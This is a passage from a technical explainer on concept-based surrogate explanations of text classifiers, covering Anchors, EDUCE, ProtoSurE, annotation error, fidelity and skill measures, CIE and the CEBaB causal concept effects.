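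Showing the annotator the whole review while asking about one sentence helps them recognize irony. It also helps when a complaint extends over two sentences, as long as a rule determines which one gets the mark. But the tone of the whole review may influence each judgement. An annotator who knows the reviewer was furious may find complaints in neutral sentences, and the counts will then partly reflect the overall verdict they are supposed to explain.

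Adding up each concept's column discards the order of the sentences. "The food was dreadful last year. It is superb now" and "The food was superb last year. It is dreadful now" both contain one sentence of praise and one of complaint. A classifier may well treat them differently, but a surrogate based on these counts cannot. Adding a concept such as "has got worse since the last visit" would distinguish these two reviews. A more general solution is to count each concept separately in the first and second halves of the text, which doubles the number of weights.

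### Repetition and the Anchors method

Repetition also causes problems for methods that explain a prediction by deleting parts of the text. Anchors looks for the shortest set of words that almost guarantees the prediction. To test a set, it makes many copies of the text, keeps the set's words in all of them and replaces each of the other words with a meaningless token half the time. By default, a set qualifies if at least 95% of the copies get the original prediction. For a review that ended "The service is not bad, prices are fine", Anchors picked "great", "not", "bad" and "fine".

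Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, studied what Anchors does with classifiers whose rules are known. One of these classifiers labels a review as positive if it contains both "very" and "good". Suppose "very" occurs m times, and Anchors keeps only "good". The prediction stays positive if at least one "very" survives, which has probability

1 − (1/2)^m

This is 93.75% for m = 4 and 96.9% for m = 5. So with a fifth "very", the word "good" alone passes the 95% threshold, and "very" drops out of the explanation even though the classifier depends on it exactly as much as before. Lopardo and colleagues ran the standard software 100 times and saw this happen in most runs. LIME avoids this problem because it removes all occurrences of a word together.

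The mathematical results cover classifiers that use word frequencies and ignore word order, but the same arithmetic applies to sentences. Suppose a classifier labels a review as negative if it contains any complaint about the service, and a review has five. Deleting each sentence with a 50% chance would leave at least one complaint in 97% of the copies, so complaints would look unimportant. This problem can be avoided by using the table of sentences and concepts to find which sentences to delete together.

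### EDUCE

*EDUCE* sidesteps repetition by using only one excerpt per concept. The model has room for a fixed number of concepts, typically ten, and it learns them during training instead of starting from a list. It processes a text in three steps:

1. For each concept, a neural network chooses a first and a last word, which gives an excerpt of 3 to 10 words.
2. The model averages the word vectors of the excerpt and uses the result to decide whether the concept is present (1) or absent (0).
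3. A linear classifier predicts the category from these ten values alone.

Without a further constraint, a concept could be a jumble of unrelated phrases. The training therefore includes a second classifier that predicts which concept an excerpt was chosen for. It can succeed only if the excerpts for each concept resemble one another and differ from those for other concepts.

To test whether this worked, Bouchacourt and Denoyer, who developed the model, trained a new classifier to match excerpts to concepts. On AG News, a dataset of news articles in four categories, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 31% when they trained the model without the second classifier. The model put 87.5% of the articles in the correct category, compared with 92.1% for a network that used the full text. Without the second classifier, the model categorized 88.2% correctly, so most of the loss in accuracy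 came from reducing each article to ten yes-or-no values.

Some of the concepts are easy to name. On beer reviews, one concept included phrases like "creamy tan head" and "beautiful golden-amber color", and 97% of the text selected for it fell in passages that people had marked as being about appearance. Others are harder to name, such as one on AG News that included "upcoming my prerogative video" and "his ever-growing swimming".

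The ones and zeros explain this model accurately because they are the only input to its final classifier, but they could be a poor description of an existing classifier whose output changes when a concept is repeated.

### ProtoSurE

ProtoSurE, the surrogate that compares sentences with prototypes, keeps every sentence and adds up graded similarities. To represent a sentence, it encodes each word as a vector and averages the vectors, giving more weight to words that influenced the language model whose predictions it is explaining (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026, *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*). A linear layer converts the sentence's similarities to the prototypes into a score for each category, and ProtoSurE sums these scores across all sentences. It shows what a prototype means by displaying the training sentence closest to it.

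The tests of ProtoSurE covered four language models and four datasets (film reviews, hotel reviews, encyclopaedia entries and consumer complaints). ProtoSurE gave the same answer as the language model 89.6% of the time on average. Agreement was 98.6% for Qwen2.5-7B on hotel reviews but 70.2% for Llama-3.2-3B on encyclopaedia entries. ProtoSurE needs few examples. With 128 hotel reviews, it matched Llama-3.1-8B on 96.5% of texts, compared with 98.4% with 1,024 reviews.

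Wei and colleagues also removed the sentences each method ranked as most important and measured how far the language model's confidence in its answer fell. The average drop was 0.19 for ProtoSurE and smaller for all four older methods. On hotel reviews, however, removing the sentences ProtoSurE selected lowered GPT-4o-mini's confidence by only 0.005. The number of prototypes ranged from 10 to 4,000, and explanations were generally more faithful with more prototypes.

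Graded scores make the length problem worse because most sentences, even unrelated ones, have some similarity to every prototype. In the earlier hotel example, the cleanliness prototype had a weight of 0.95, and the sentence about a spotless room added 0.87 to the positive score. Ten unrelated sentences with a similarity of 0.1 to that prototype would together add 0.95. A yes-or-no threshold would set all ten to zero, but it would also treat a barely clean room and a spotless one the same.

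### How often annotators are wrong

Annotators do well on concepts with a clear definition. *UNMASK* checked language models against a program that could tell for certain whether a feature was present, and reports 93.9% agreement for Qwen3-32B. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) tested language models on two subtler concepts, ambition and envy. Four people labelled several hundred examples of each, and the models matched their labels 92% of the time. Ordinary text would probably be harder, because the labellers marked uncertain examples as borderline and the test set favoured examples on which they agreed.

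*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human annotators from earlier studies. The models' average agreement with a human annotator was about 0.89 on texts where the other annotators agreed with each other, and 0.66 on texts where they disagreed. Many of these disagreements probably come from the text or the definition of the concept, so a better model would not remove them.

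### What errors do to the weights

Suppose the annotator's count equals the true count plus a random error that has nothing to do with the text. If the surrogate has only one concept, with true weight w, the fitted weight is on average

w × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity varies from text to text. The error adds variation to the count that has no relation to the classifier's output, so the fitted line is flatter. If the true counts have a variance of 1 and the errors a variance of 0.25, a weight of 1.0 shrinks to 1/1.25 = 0.8. For logistic regression, a common choice when the output is a category, the formula is only approximate, as *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* explains.

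Annotation errors distort the weights of rare concepts most. If a concept occurs in 2% of texts and an annotator is right 95% of the time, whether or not the concept is present, then out of 1,000 texts the annotator correctly marks 19 and wrongly marks 49. Most of the marked texts therefore don't contain the concept, and in a linear surrogate that uses concept presence, a weight of 1.0 shrinks to about 0.28. A reader who compares weights would wrongly conclude that the concept barely affects the classifier's output.

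With several concepts, the lost weight can shift to other concepts. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, both of which rise in hot weather. Over 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49, which vanished when the analysis controlled for the recorded temperature. When the analysis used people's rough ratings of the heat instead, a correlation of 0.33 remained, which would wrongly suggest that ice cream is dangerous.

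Errors in counting one concept can shift weight to a correlated concept that the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier responds to praise for the food with a weight of 1.0 and ignores mentions of dessert. The two true counts each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The annotator counts mentions of dessert perfectly but makes errors with a variance of 0.25 when counting praise. A linear surrogate will then give praise a weight of 0.72 and dessert a weight of 0.17. The dessert count gets weight because it carries information about praise that the noisy praise count has lost.

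More data makes the analyst surer of an effect that doesn't exist, because the weight of 0.17 remains while its margin of error shrinks. Westfall and Yarkoni show that a standard significance test, which should give a false positive 5% of the time, can give one 76% of the time with 30,000 observations and unreliable measurements.

All this assumes that errors are random. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) gives an example of systematic errors. Perspective, a widely used tool for detecting toxic comments, agreed with human labels on 92% of 448,000 comments, but it wrongly labelled comments as toxic more often when the writer mentioned their race or ethnicity. Comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic when labelled by Perspective, but not when labelled by people.

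Systematic errors can also make an explanation look better than it is. If the annotator and the classifier both mistake mentions of ethnicity for hostility, a count of "hostile" sentences will predict the classifier's output very well, but the explanation will hide the classifier's error from an auditor.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend having people label a sample of the texts and using those labels to correct the estimates. In simulations, this made even biased tools useful. Of the 48 studies they reviewed, only one made such a correction.

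### Screening concepts by agreement

Labelling a sample by hand takes time for every concept on a long list. A cheaper check is to have two annotators apply the same definition separately and drop the concept if they disagree too often. Plain agreement is misleading for rare concepts. Two annotators who each mark 5% of texts at random will agree on 90.5% of them, mostly because both leave a text unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

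κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The random annotators get a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

Wang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, build this check into the search for concepts. A language model looks at pairs of similar texts with different labels and proposes a feature that might explain the difference. Two other models, from different companies, then mark which texts have the feature. The method keeps the feature only if the two models' kappa is at least 0.70 and the feature improves predictions. Each feature is marked as present or absent in a whole text, so there are no counts.

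The method averaged 70.8% accuracy on ten classification tasks, about the same as Text Bottleneck Models (70.7%), but its features were much easier to apply consistently. In one part of the study, 194 people marked texts for features from two of the tasks, detecting sarcasm and recognising science and technology news.

| Average kappa between people | Features screened for agreement | Text Bottleneck Model concepts |
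|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Science and technology news | 0.68 | 0.45 |

Another 38 people, for a total of 232, rated how much each feature gave away the answer. The screened features did better on all ten tasks. A Text Bottleneck Model for sports news relied on "mention of athlete or sports team". That feature alone identified sports articles with 97.2% accuracy, so it nearly restated the category.

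These comparisons make the screening look somewhat better than it is, because many of the features are fixed text patterns, such as a final game score, which a program finds the same way every time. Features that require reading comprehension are a better test. For five of them on the science and technology task, the average kappa was 0.75 between language models but only 0.39 between people. The two models may have learned similar habits from similar training data, in which case their agreement shows little about whether a person would recognise the concept.

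Wang and colleagues also derive a limit on the annotators' error rate:

error rate ≤ (1 − √κ) / 2

A kappa of 0.70 implies that each annotator is wrong on at most about 8% of texts, but only if both make errors equally often and independently. Their errors are not independent if they share habits. The same formula gives 19% for the human kappa of 0.39.

The screening also removes concepts that a classifier may use. On sarcasm, the accuracy was 57.5%, compared with 70.5% for the Text Bottleneck Model, which used vague concepts such as "mock sincerity". People disagree about what counts as mock sincerity, but a classifier could still respond to something very similar. Dropping the concept makes the rest of the table more reliable but leaves that influence out of the explanation.

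## How counts are related to the classifier's predictions

The last step relates the counts in the annotator's table to the classifier's own predictions, not to the correct labels. Suppose 80 reviews complain about the service. The customers rated 50 of those visits as negative, but the classifier labels 60 of the reviews negative. An analysis of the customers' ratings alone would not show that the classifier labels reviews with these complaints negative more often than the customers do.

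The choice of target can matter a great deal. *Faithful to What?* (2025) compared linear surrogates of neural networks with linear models fitted directly to the data. Some surrogates matched the network closely but predicted the real outcomes much worse than the direct models. This is acceptable for an explanation because, as Burger (2026) points out in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, a surrogate may faithfully reproduce the errors of the model it imitates.

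### One concept at a time

The simplest analysis compares how often a single concept occurs under each prediction. Suppose a classifier labels 100 of 200 reviews negative. Complaints about the service occur in 60 of those 100 reviews and in 20 of the other 100.

| | Called negative | Not called negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complains about the service | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Does not complain | 40 | 80 | 120 |
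| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Four common measures summarise this table.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate difference | 60/100 − 20/100 | 0.40 | Complaints are 40 percentage points more common in reviews called negative than in the rest |
| Lift | 0.60 / 0.40 | 1.5 | Complaints are 1.5 times as common in reviews called negative as in all reviews |
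| Confidence | 60/80 | 0.75 | The classifier calls three quarters of the reviews with a complaint negative |
| Log odds ratio | ln(3 / 0.5) = ln 6 | 1.79 | The odds of a negative label are six times as high with a complaint as without one |

The 0.40 in the lift calculation is the share of all 200 reviews that contain a complaint (80/200), and it equals the rate difference only by coincidence. The odds in the last row are 60 to 20, or 3, for reviews with a complaint, and 40 to 80, or 0.5, for reviews without one.

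Confidence is the easiest of the four to understand, but also to misread. A value of 0.75 is high here because the classifier calls only half of all reviews negative. If it called 90% of them negative, 0.75 would mean that complaints make a negative label less likely. Lift accounts for this, since it also equals confidence divided by the overall share of negative labels (0.75 / 0.50 = 1.5). But lifts for classes of different sizes are hard to compare, because the highest possible lift is 2 for a class with half the reviews and 100 for a class with 1% of them.

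Confidence and lift also depend on the mix of texts. Suppose the analyst adds 900 reviews that the classifier does not call negative, a fifth of which contain a complaint. Confidence falls from 0.75 to 0.23 and lift rises from 1.5 to 2.5, although the classifier is the same. The rate difference and the odds ratio stay at 0.40 and 6, which is a good reason to prefer them when an analyst has picked equal numbers of texts from each class.

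With 200 reviews, all of these figures are rough. The standard error of the log odds ratio is

√(1/60 + 1/20 + 1/40 + 1/80) = 0.32

which gives a 95% interval for the odds ratio of about 3.2 to 11.3. An analyst who tests dozens of concepts will also find some associations by luck. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, asked language models to choose between pairs of numbers, baby names or invented cities, and recorded how often items with a given feature won. For comparison, they also let random rankings decide the winners. Under one of these rankings, the larger number won only 41% of the time, which looks like a dislike of large numbers. Shuffling the classifier's predictions among the reviews would provide a similar check on concepts.

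All four measures use only whether a concept is present. To see whether the count also matters, the analyst can group the 80 reviews that contain a complaint by their number of complaints.

| Complaints in the review | Reviews | Called negative | Log odds of a negative label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 40 (33%) | −0.69 |
| 1 | 40 | 25 (63%) | 0.51 |
| 2 | 40 | 35 (88%) | 1.95 |

The first complaint adds 1.20 to the log odds and the second adds 1.44. These increases are nearly equal, so a model that adds a fixed amount per complaint would fit these reviews well. If the second increase had been close to zero, whether a review contains any complaint would have been a better measure than the number of complaints.

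### Several concepts at once

Concepts often occur together, and the measures above cannot show which of them the classifier responds to. In tests by Blumer and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash chose the larger number 78% of the time and the number with the larger digit sum 62% of the time. Larger numbers tend to have larger digit sums, so the second preference may be a by-product of the first.

They therefore also fitted a logistic regression to all the features together. Some features looked stronger alone, and others looked stronger in the regression. Other preferences add noise to a feature's separate win rate and pull it towards 50%. The regression may shift weight from one feature to a correlated one that predicts slightly better.

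A logistic surrogate for reviews has the same weighted sum as the linear surrogate, but the sum gives the log odds of a positive label:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w_1 n_1 + w_2 n_2 + … + w_K n_K

where p is the probability of a positive label. With the earlier baseline of 0.2 and weights of 0.8 for praise and −0.6 for complaints, the review with one sentence of praise and three complaints scores −0.8, which corresponds to a 31% probability of a positive label.

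Each concept contributes its coefficient times its count, here 0.8 for praise and −1.8 for the complaints. These contributions compare the review with an imaginary one that contains none of the concepts. An analyst can instead compare it with the average review. If the average review has 1.5 sentences of praise and one complaint, the contributions become −0.4 and −1.2, and the baseline rises to 0.8. The total is the same, but praise now contributes negatively because the review has less of it than average. Both sets of contributions are correct, so an explanation should state which comparison it uses.

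In a logistic surrogate where the complaint count has a coefficient of −0.6, each further complaint multiplies the odds of a positive label by e^−0.6, or about 0.55. The effect on the probability depends on the starting point. A complaint lowers a 50% probability to 35%, but a 95% probability only to 91%. A linear surrogate for probabilities would subtract the same amount for each complaint, so it can produce values outside the range from 0 to 1. In Burger's tests on census data, this happened for 18% of the outputs of linear surrogates fitted with LIME's usual sampling.

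If the classifier reports probabilities, the surrogate can learn from them instead of from the final labels. Labels discard information, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become "positive". In an artificial two-dimensional example, Burger found almost no difference between learning from labels and learning from probabilities, with average squared errors of 0.0536 and 0.0537. This is encouraging for studying classifiers that return only labels, though a text classifier may behave differently.

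Researchers already read the coefficients of such surrogates as descriptions of large models. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) asks a language model about many simulated patients, fits a regression to its answers and uses the coefficients to look for medical errors and biases. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) studied language models that judge which of two answers is better. They gave pairs of answers graded scores on 32 features and fitted a logistic regression to each judge's choices. For each feature, they then calculated how much the predicted chance of winning changes with that feature when the others are held constant.

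The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about four percentage points lower than for human judges on a feature for fulfilling a possibly sensitive request instead of refusing it. But the 32 features predicted the judges' choices only moderately well. Given one pair in which the judge chose the first answer and one in which it chose the second, the regression ranked them correctly 61% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The coefficients describe real tendencies, but individual choices depend mostly on things the features don't measure.

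### Interactions and decision trees

In a weighted sum, a concept has the same effect whatever else the text contains. Suppose a classifier treats "mentions a long wait" as negative unless the reviewer adds that the food was worth it. A linear or logistic surrogate can represent this only with an extra term, the product of the two counts. Thirty concepts form 435 pairs, so adding every product would make the explanation hard to read and require far more texts to fit.

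A decision tree handles such cases without extra terms. It checks one condition at a time, and each result determines what it checks next. For example, a tree might first check whether a review contains two or more complaints about the service and, if so, predict "negative". Otherwise it might check whether the review praises the food, and predict "positive" if it does and "negative" if it doesn't. The explanation of a prediction is the series of results that led to it. This tree would classify a review with two complaints about the service and ten sentences of praise as negative, while the logistic surrogate above would classify it as strongly positive. Running the classifier on such reviews would show which surrogate describes it better.

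*SurroCBM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested trees on classifiers of images that each show three handwritten digits. Its method learns the concepts, such as the value of the third digit, together with the tree, and penalises both the number of concepts the tree uses and the tree's size.

| What the classifier predicts | Concepts used | Questions in the tree | Accuracy | Accuracy after training on extra generated images |
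|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first digit | 1 | 2 | 93.6% | 96.0% |
| Whether the second and third digits are equal | 2 | 8 | 88.2% | 94.5% |
| The sum of the three digits | 3 | 27 | 51.6% | 73.2% |

Pan and colleagues attribute the low accuracy in the last row to the ten possible sums. Trees are also badly suited to addition, which a linear formula expresses in three terms. Equality suits trees but not linear formulas, because no weighted sum of two digits shows whether they are the same. So it is worth fitting both kinds of surrogate to a classifier whose workings are unknown.

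Another option is to explain predictions with rules that have exceptions. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) do this for language models that flag harmful text. For each text, a second language model proposes concepts for and against the label, and a check removes those that the most influential words do not support. For example, one classifier flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking, and the explanation was that it did so because of "cutting off heads" and despite the "culinary context". Their method, GloVE, then merges similar concepts from many texts into general rules of this form. The rules depend on whether a concept is present, not on how often it occurs.

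### Concepts that occur together

Near-duplicate concepts can have very different weights that fit equally well, as with "complains about the service" and "criticises the staff". Weaker correlations cause a milder form of the same problem. If two counts have a correlation of r, the standard error of each weight in a linear surrogate grows by a factor of

1 / √(1 − r²)

compared with uncorrelated counts. The factor is 1.25 for a correlation of 0.6, 2.3 for 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99. At a correlation of 0.9, the analyst would need about five times as many texts to get back to the original precision.

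The surrogate's predictions barely get worse, so checking how closely they match the classifier's is not enough to detect the problem. Burger fitted surrogates around 250 individual records from the census data. The most important feature changed in 8% of cases when he refitted them on a second sample drawn the same way, and in 20% when he shuffled each feature separately, which breaks the links between features. The average squared difference from the classifier's predictions rose only from 0.00642 to 0.00656.

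Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation can match a classifier perfectly and still mislead people about which features it uses. This can happen when the features mentioned in the explanation contain enough information to reconstruct the ones it omits. They built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, and an explanation that omitted both and cited facts such as earlier jail terms. Legal experts were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier when they saw that explanation as when they saw the actual rules.

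The simplest precaution is to refit the surrogate on several random samples of the texts and report the range of each concept's weight. If two weights vary widely but their sum is stable, the analyst can merge the concepts or report only their joint effect. Separating their effects requires texts in which one concept's count varies without the other's, and the analyst may have to create these by editing existing texts.

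Analysts also use penalties to keep the weights under control. The lasso, the usual way to get a short explanation, minimises

disagreement with the classifier + λ (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_K|)

where a larger λ pushes more weights to exactly zero. If the counts are uncorrelated and on a common scale, the penalty simply moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount. With an amount of 0.1, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.7 and a weight of 0.05 disappears. The surviving weights are therefore too small, and analysts often refit the surrogate without the penalty, using only the surviving concepts.

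For two concepts with identical counts, the lasso rules out weights of −1.0 and +0.4 because their penalty is 1.4λ, while the penalty for −0.3 and −0.3 is only 0.6λ. But the penalty for −0.6 and 0 is also 0.6λ. With real counts, which are never quite identical, the lasso tends to keep whichever concept predicts slightly better in the sample and drop the other. A concept it drops may therefore matter just as much to the classifier as one it keeps. Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights, divides the weight evenly between the two concepts but doesn't shorten the list.

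Wedgwood and colleagues also used the lasso to choose 32 features from a set of 128. The chosen features predicted GPT-5.1's judgements slightly better than 32 features learned directly (63% against 61% on the ranking measure). However, at most 17 of the chosen features had a description that passed a check against new examples, compared with 18 of those learned directly.

### Measuring fidelity

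Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs agree with the classifier's on a given set of texts. For labels, it is usually the share of texts to which both give the same label, which is the definition in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023). For numerical outputs, a common measure is

R² = 1 − Σ(g(x) − f(x))² / Σ(f(x) − f̄)²

where g(x) is the surrogate's output for text x, f(x) is the classifier's output and f̄ is the classifier's average output. An R² of 1 means perfect agreement. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model questioned medical prediction models and wrote surrogates for them. Their average R² was 0.976, and they missed the log odds by 0.126 on average, which is about three percentage points for a patient with a 50% risk. Readers should check which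 way a reported figure runs, because *ExplainReduce* (2025) uses "fidelity" for the average error, so that lower is better.

The analyst must measure fidelity on texts that were not used to fit the surrogate. A surrogate with 30 weights can fit 40 reviews almost perfectly by matching patterns peculiar to those reviews. If the analyst also used the classifier's predictions to search for concepts, three separate sets of texts are needed: one for choosing the concepts, one for fitting the weights and one for measuring fidelity.

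High agreement can still mean very little. If a classifier calls 90% of reviews positive, a surrogate that always answers "positive" has a fidelity of 90% and explains nothing. A useful figure compares the surrogate with this constant guess:

skill = (fidelity − fidelity of the constant guess) / (1 − fidelity of the constant guess)

A surrogate with 92% fidelity to this classifier has a skill of only 0.20. In the earlier example of 200 reviews, the rule "negative if it contains a complaint" agrees with the classifier on 140 reviews, or 70%. The constant guess agrees on 50%, so the rule's skill is 0.40. The rule has much lower fidelity than the first surrogate, but it is more informative about its classifier. Burger proposes the same comparison for probabilities, using squared errors. R² already includes this comparison, because always guessing the average output gives an R² of 0.

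Gajcin and colleagues show that raw agreement can be very misleading. They compared GloVE's explanations of the harm classifier LlamaGuard with those of GELPE, which builds a decision tree from words. Besides agreement, they report F1, which combines the share of texts flagged by the surrogate that the classifier also flags with the share of texts flagged by the classifier that the surrogate also flags.

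| Dataset | Agreement, GloVE | Agreement, GELPE | F1, GloVE | F1, GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| XSTest | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.08 |

For example, suppose LlamaGuard flags 30 of 100 texts, and the word rules flag only three of those and no others. The two agree on 73 texts, but the rules flag only a tenth of the texts that LlamaGuard flags, so their F1 is 0.18.

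Fidelity also depends on which inputs the test includes. *AtomEx* (2026), which explains image classifiers, reports 99% fidelity for deciding whether an image belongs to a class, but most of the test images were unrelated to the class. When the images came from closely related classes, the surrogate accepted many that the classifier rejected. In Burger's two-dimensional example, the surrogates' skill was 0.74 over the whole area tested but 0.26 near the points they were meant to explain, where the classifier was undecided. For reviews, it makes sense to report fidelity separately for borderline cases and for the classifier's known mistakes.

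### Confident Itemsets Explanation

Confident Itemsets Explanation (CIE), the general method behind BioCIE, relates concepts to predictions without fitting any weights. Moradi and Samwald tested it on 3,655 short medical passages in eight classes, which describe how the diseases and treatments in a passage are related. They trained the classifiers on 2,924 passages and explained their predictions on the other 731. The method has three steps:

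1. **Map.** MetaMap turns each passage into a set of medical concepts, which records presence only.
2. **Select.** The method groups the passages by predicted class and keeps the concepts whose confidence for a class is at least 0.7. It then combines these into pairs and larger sets, and keeps a set if it also reaches 0.7 and all its parts qualify. Each single concept or combination that it keeps is a confident itemset.
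3. **Add up.** To explain a passage, the method finds all the itemsets it contains and adds up their confidence values for each class. The class with the highest total is the surrogate's prediction. If no itemset matches, the surrogate predicts the most frequent class.

One passage reads "Sequelae include severe developmental delay and asymmetric double hemiplegia." BioBERT classified it as about a disorder only. The explanation lists sequelae (1.0), severe developmental delay (0.75) and hemiplegia (0.75), for a total of 2.5.

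Adding up itemsets can count the same evidence more than once. Moradi and Samwald (2020), in *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*, applied the method to single words in questions, which a classifier sorted into 50 types. For "Where is Mile High Stadium?", the words "where" (0.888) and "stadium" (0.666) both supported a location, and the pair added another 1.0. The classifier mistook another question, which asked which singer's theme song was "When the Moon Comes over the Mountain", for a question about a mountain. The method reproduced this error by a narrow margin, with "mountain" scoring 0.666 for a mountain and "when" scoring 0.661 for a date.

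The formula printed for confidence is the formula for lift, but the printed values look like confidence in the usual sense. For the 200 reviews, the formula would give complaints a value of 1.5 instead of 0.75. The threshold of 0.7 also fits the usual sense better, because a lift of 0.7 would admit concepts that are rarer in the class than elsewhere. Among the question types, the word "substance" has a value of 1.0 for questions about substances. If that were lift, it would mean the word had no association with the class. A word found only in a class with a fiftieth of the questions would have a lift of 50.

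The difference also affects the predictions because the method adds up the values. Lift gives rare classes much larger totals, while shares favour common classes.

Some of these confidence values rest on very little evidence. In the list for substances, words such as "ribavirin" and "saliva" have a confidence of 1.0 but occur in only 2.9% of the questions in the class, which is consistent with one question out of 34. A word that occurs in only one question always has a confidence of 1.0 for the class the classifier gave that question.

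Moradi and Samwald compared CIE on the medical passages with LIME and with MUSE, which produces two-level if-then rules. Lakkaraju and Bastani describe an outer rule that picks out a group of cases and inner rules that assign labels within it. MUSE builds its rules from frequent combinations of features, but Moradi and Samwald, who adapted it to use concepts, argue that frequent concepts often fail to distinguish between classes. The table shows each method's fidelity to BioBERT. A unit is an itemset for CIE, a weighted concept for LIME and a rule for MUSE.

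| Method | Explanations of single predictions | Class explanations, 10 units | Class explanations, 30 units | Class explanations, 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIE | 0.917 | 0.698 | 0.819 | 0.890 |
| LIME | 0.849 | 0.641 | 0.757 | 0.831 |
| MUSE | 0.775 | 0.633 | 0.716 | 0.805 |

On a second classifier, an older type of neural network called an LSTM, CIE scored 0.908 for single predictions and again came first. With 731 passages, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so its lead over LIME is unlikely to be due to chance. High fidelity requires a long explanation of up to 400 units, 50 for each of eight classes. The figures may also overstate CIE's fidelity, because the paper does not say whether the itemsets came from the same passages used to measure it. If they did, concepts that occur only once would have helped CIE reproduce predictions it had already been given.

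The paper also does not report the fidelity of always guessing the most common class, which can be high. In the tests on single words, fidelity to a spam classifier on a collection of text messages was 0.910 for CIE, 0.832 for LIME and 0.731 for MUSE. About 87% of the messages are not spam, so always answering "not spam" would probably have scored higher than LIME and MUSE, and CIE's skill would be only about 0.3. The fidelity of always guessing the most common class is unknown for the medical passages. CIE makes that guess whenever no itemset matches, so an unknown part of its 0.917 comes from passages for which it has no explanation.

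## How the explanation is tested by changing texts and by asking people to predict

High fidelity on ordinary reviews doesn't show that the classifier uses the surrogate's concepts. Suppose nearly every review that praises the food also mentions dessert, and the classifier responds only to the praise. A surrogate that puts all its weight on dessert will still have high fidelity. Deleting the mention of dessert and keeping the praise reveals the mistake, because the surrogate's output falls while the classifier's stays the same.

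### The concept effect

The concept effect is the change in the classifier's output when one concept in a text changes and the rest stays the same. Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, call the effect for a single text the individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE:

ICaCE(x, c → c′) = f(x′) − f(x)

Here x is a text in which the concept has the value c, and x′ is what the same person would have written about the same experience if the value had been c′. The person could have written many such texts, so the effect is strictly an average over them, but in practice there is usually one edited version. The classifier's output f is a list of scores, one per label.

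The causal concept effect, or CaCE, is the average over N pairs of texts with the same change:

CaCE(c → c′) = (1/N) Σ ICaCE(x_i, c → c′)

Because CaCE is an average, it can be zero even when a concept changes the classifier's score for every text. This happens if the concept raises the scores of half the texts and lowers those of the other half by the same amount.

An explanation also implies an effect for each change, E(x, c → c′). The ICaCE-Error measures how far these implied effects are from the real ones:

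ICaCE-Error = (1/N) Σ Dist(ICaCE(x_i, c → c′), E(x_i, c → c′))

Abraham and colleagues use three distances. Suppose that removing a complaint lowers a review's negative score by 0.3 and raises its positive score by 0.3. The table shows the result of applying each distance to two wrong explanations.

| Implied effect (negative, positive) | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance | Difference in size |
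|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1, +0.1 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| +0.3, −0.3 | 2 | 0.85 | 0 |

Only the Euclidean distance penalises both explanations. Cosine distance doesn't penalise the first because it ignores the size of an effect, and the difference in size doesn't penalise the second, which has the effect backwards, because it ignores direction.

### Restaurant reviews edited by people

CEBaB is a dataset for measuring these errors. It starts from 2,299 reviews on the restaurant site OpenTable. Online workers edited them to make one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned. In a simplified example, an edit to "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" makes the waiter friendly. The originals and edited versions total 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled the aspects of each text and five gave it a star rating.

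For 99% of the edits, most labellers agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value. Two texts form a pair only if they come from the same original and their labels differ on only one aspect. This keeps the other three aspects constant, but unlabelled properties, such as price or length, are not checked, and many edits were extensive.

Abraham and colleagues trained BERT to predict the star ratings, using only one text from each group of related texts so it could not learn the effects by comparing versions. They then measured how much BERT's predicted rating rose when an aspect went from negative to positive.

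| Aspect | Rise in BERT's rating (stars) | Rise in people's ratings (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 |

They consider the two columns well aligned, and the order is the same in both. But BERT reacts about 45% more strongly to service than people do, and an explanation fitted to people's ratings would not capture this difference.

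They compared seven ways of predicting BERT's reaction to an edit without seeing the edited text. A simple baseline did best. It looks for another original review whose four aspects have the values that the edited review should have, runs the classifier on it and takes the difference between that output and the output for the review being edited. Only two other methods, the S-Learner and INLP, matched it on any of the distances. The S-Learner is a surrogate. INLP removes information about a concept from the classifier's internal representation, and it tied for first on cosine distance.

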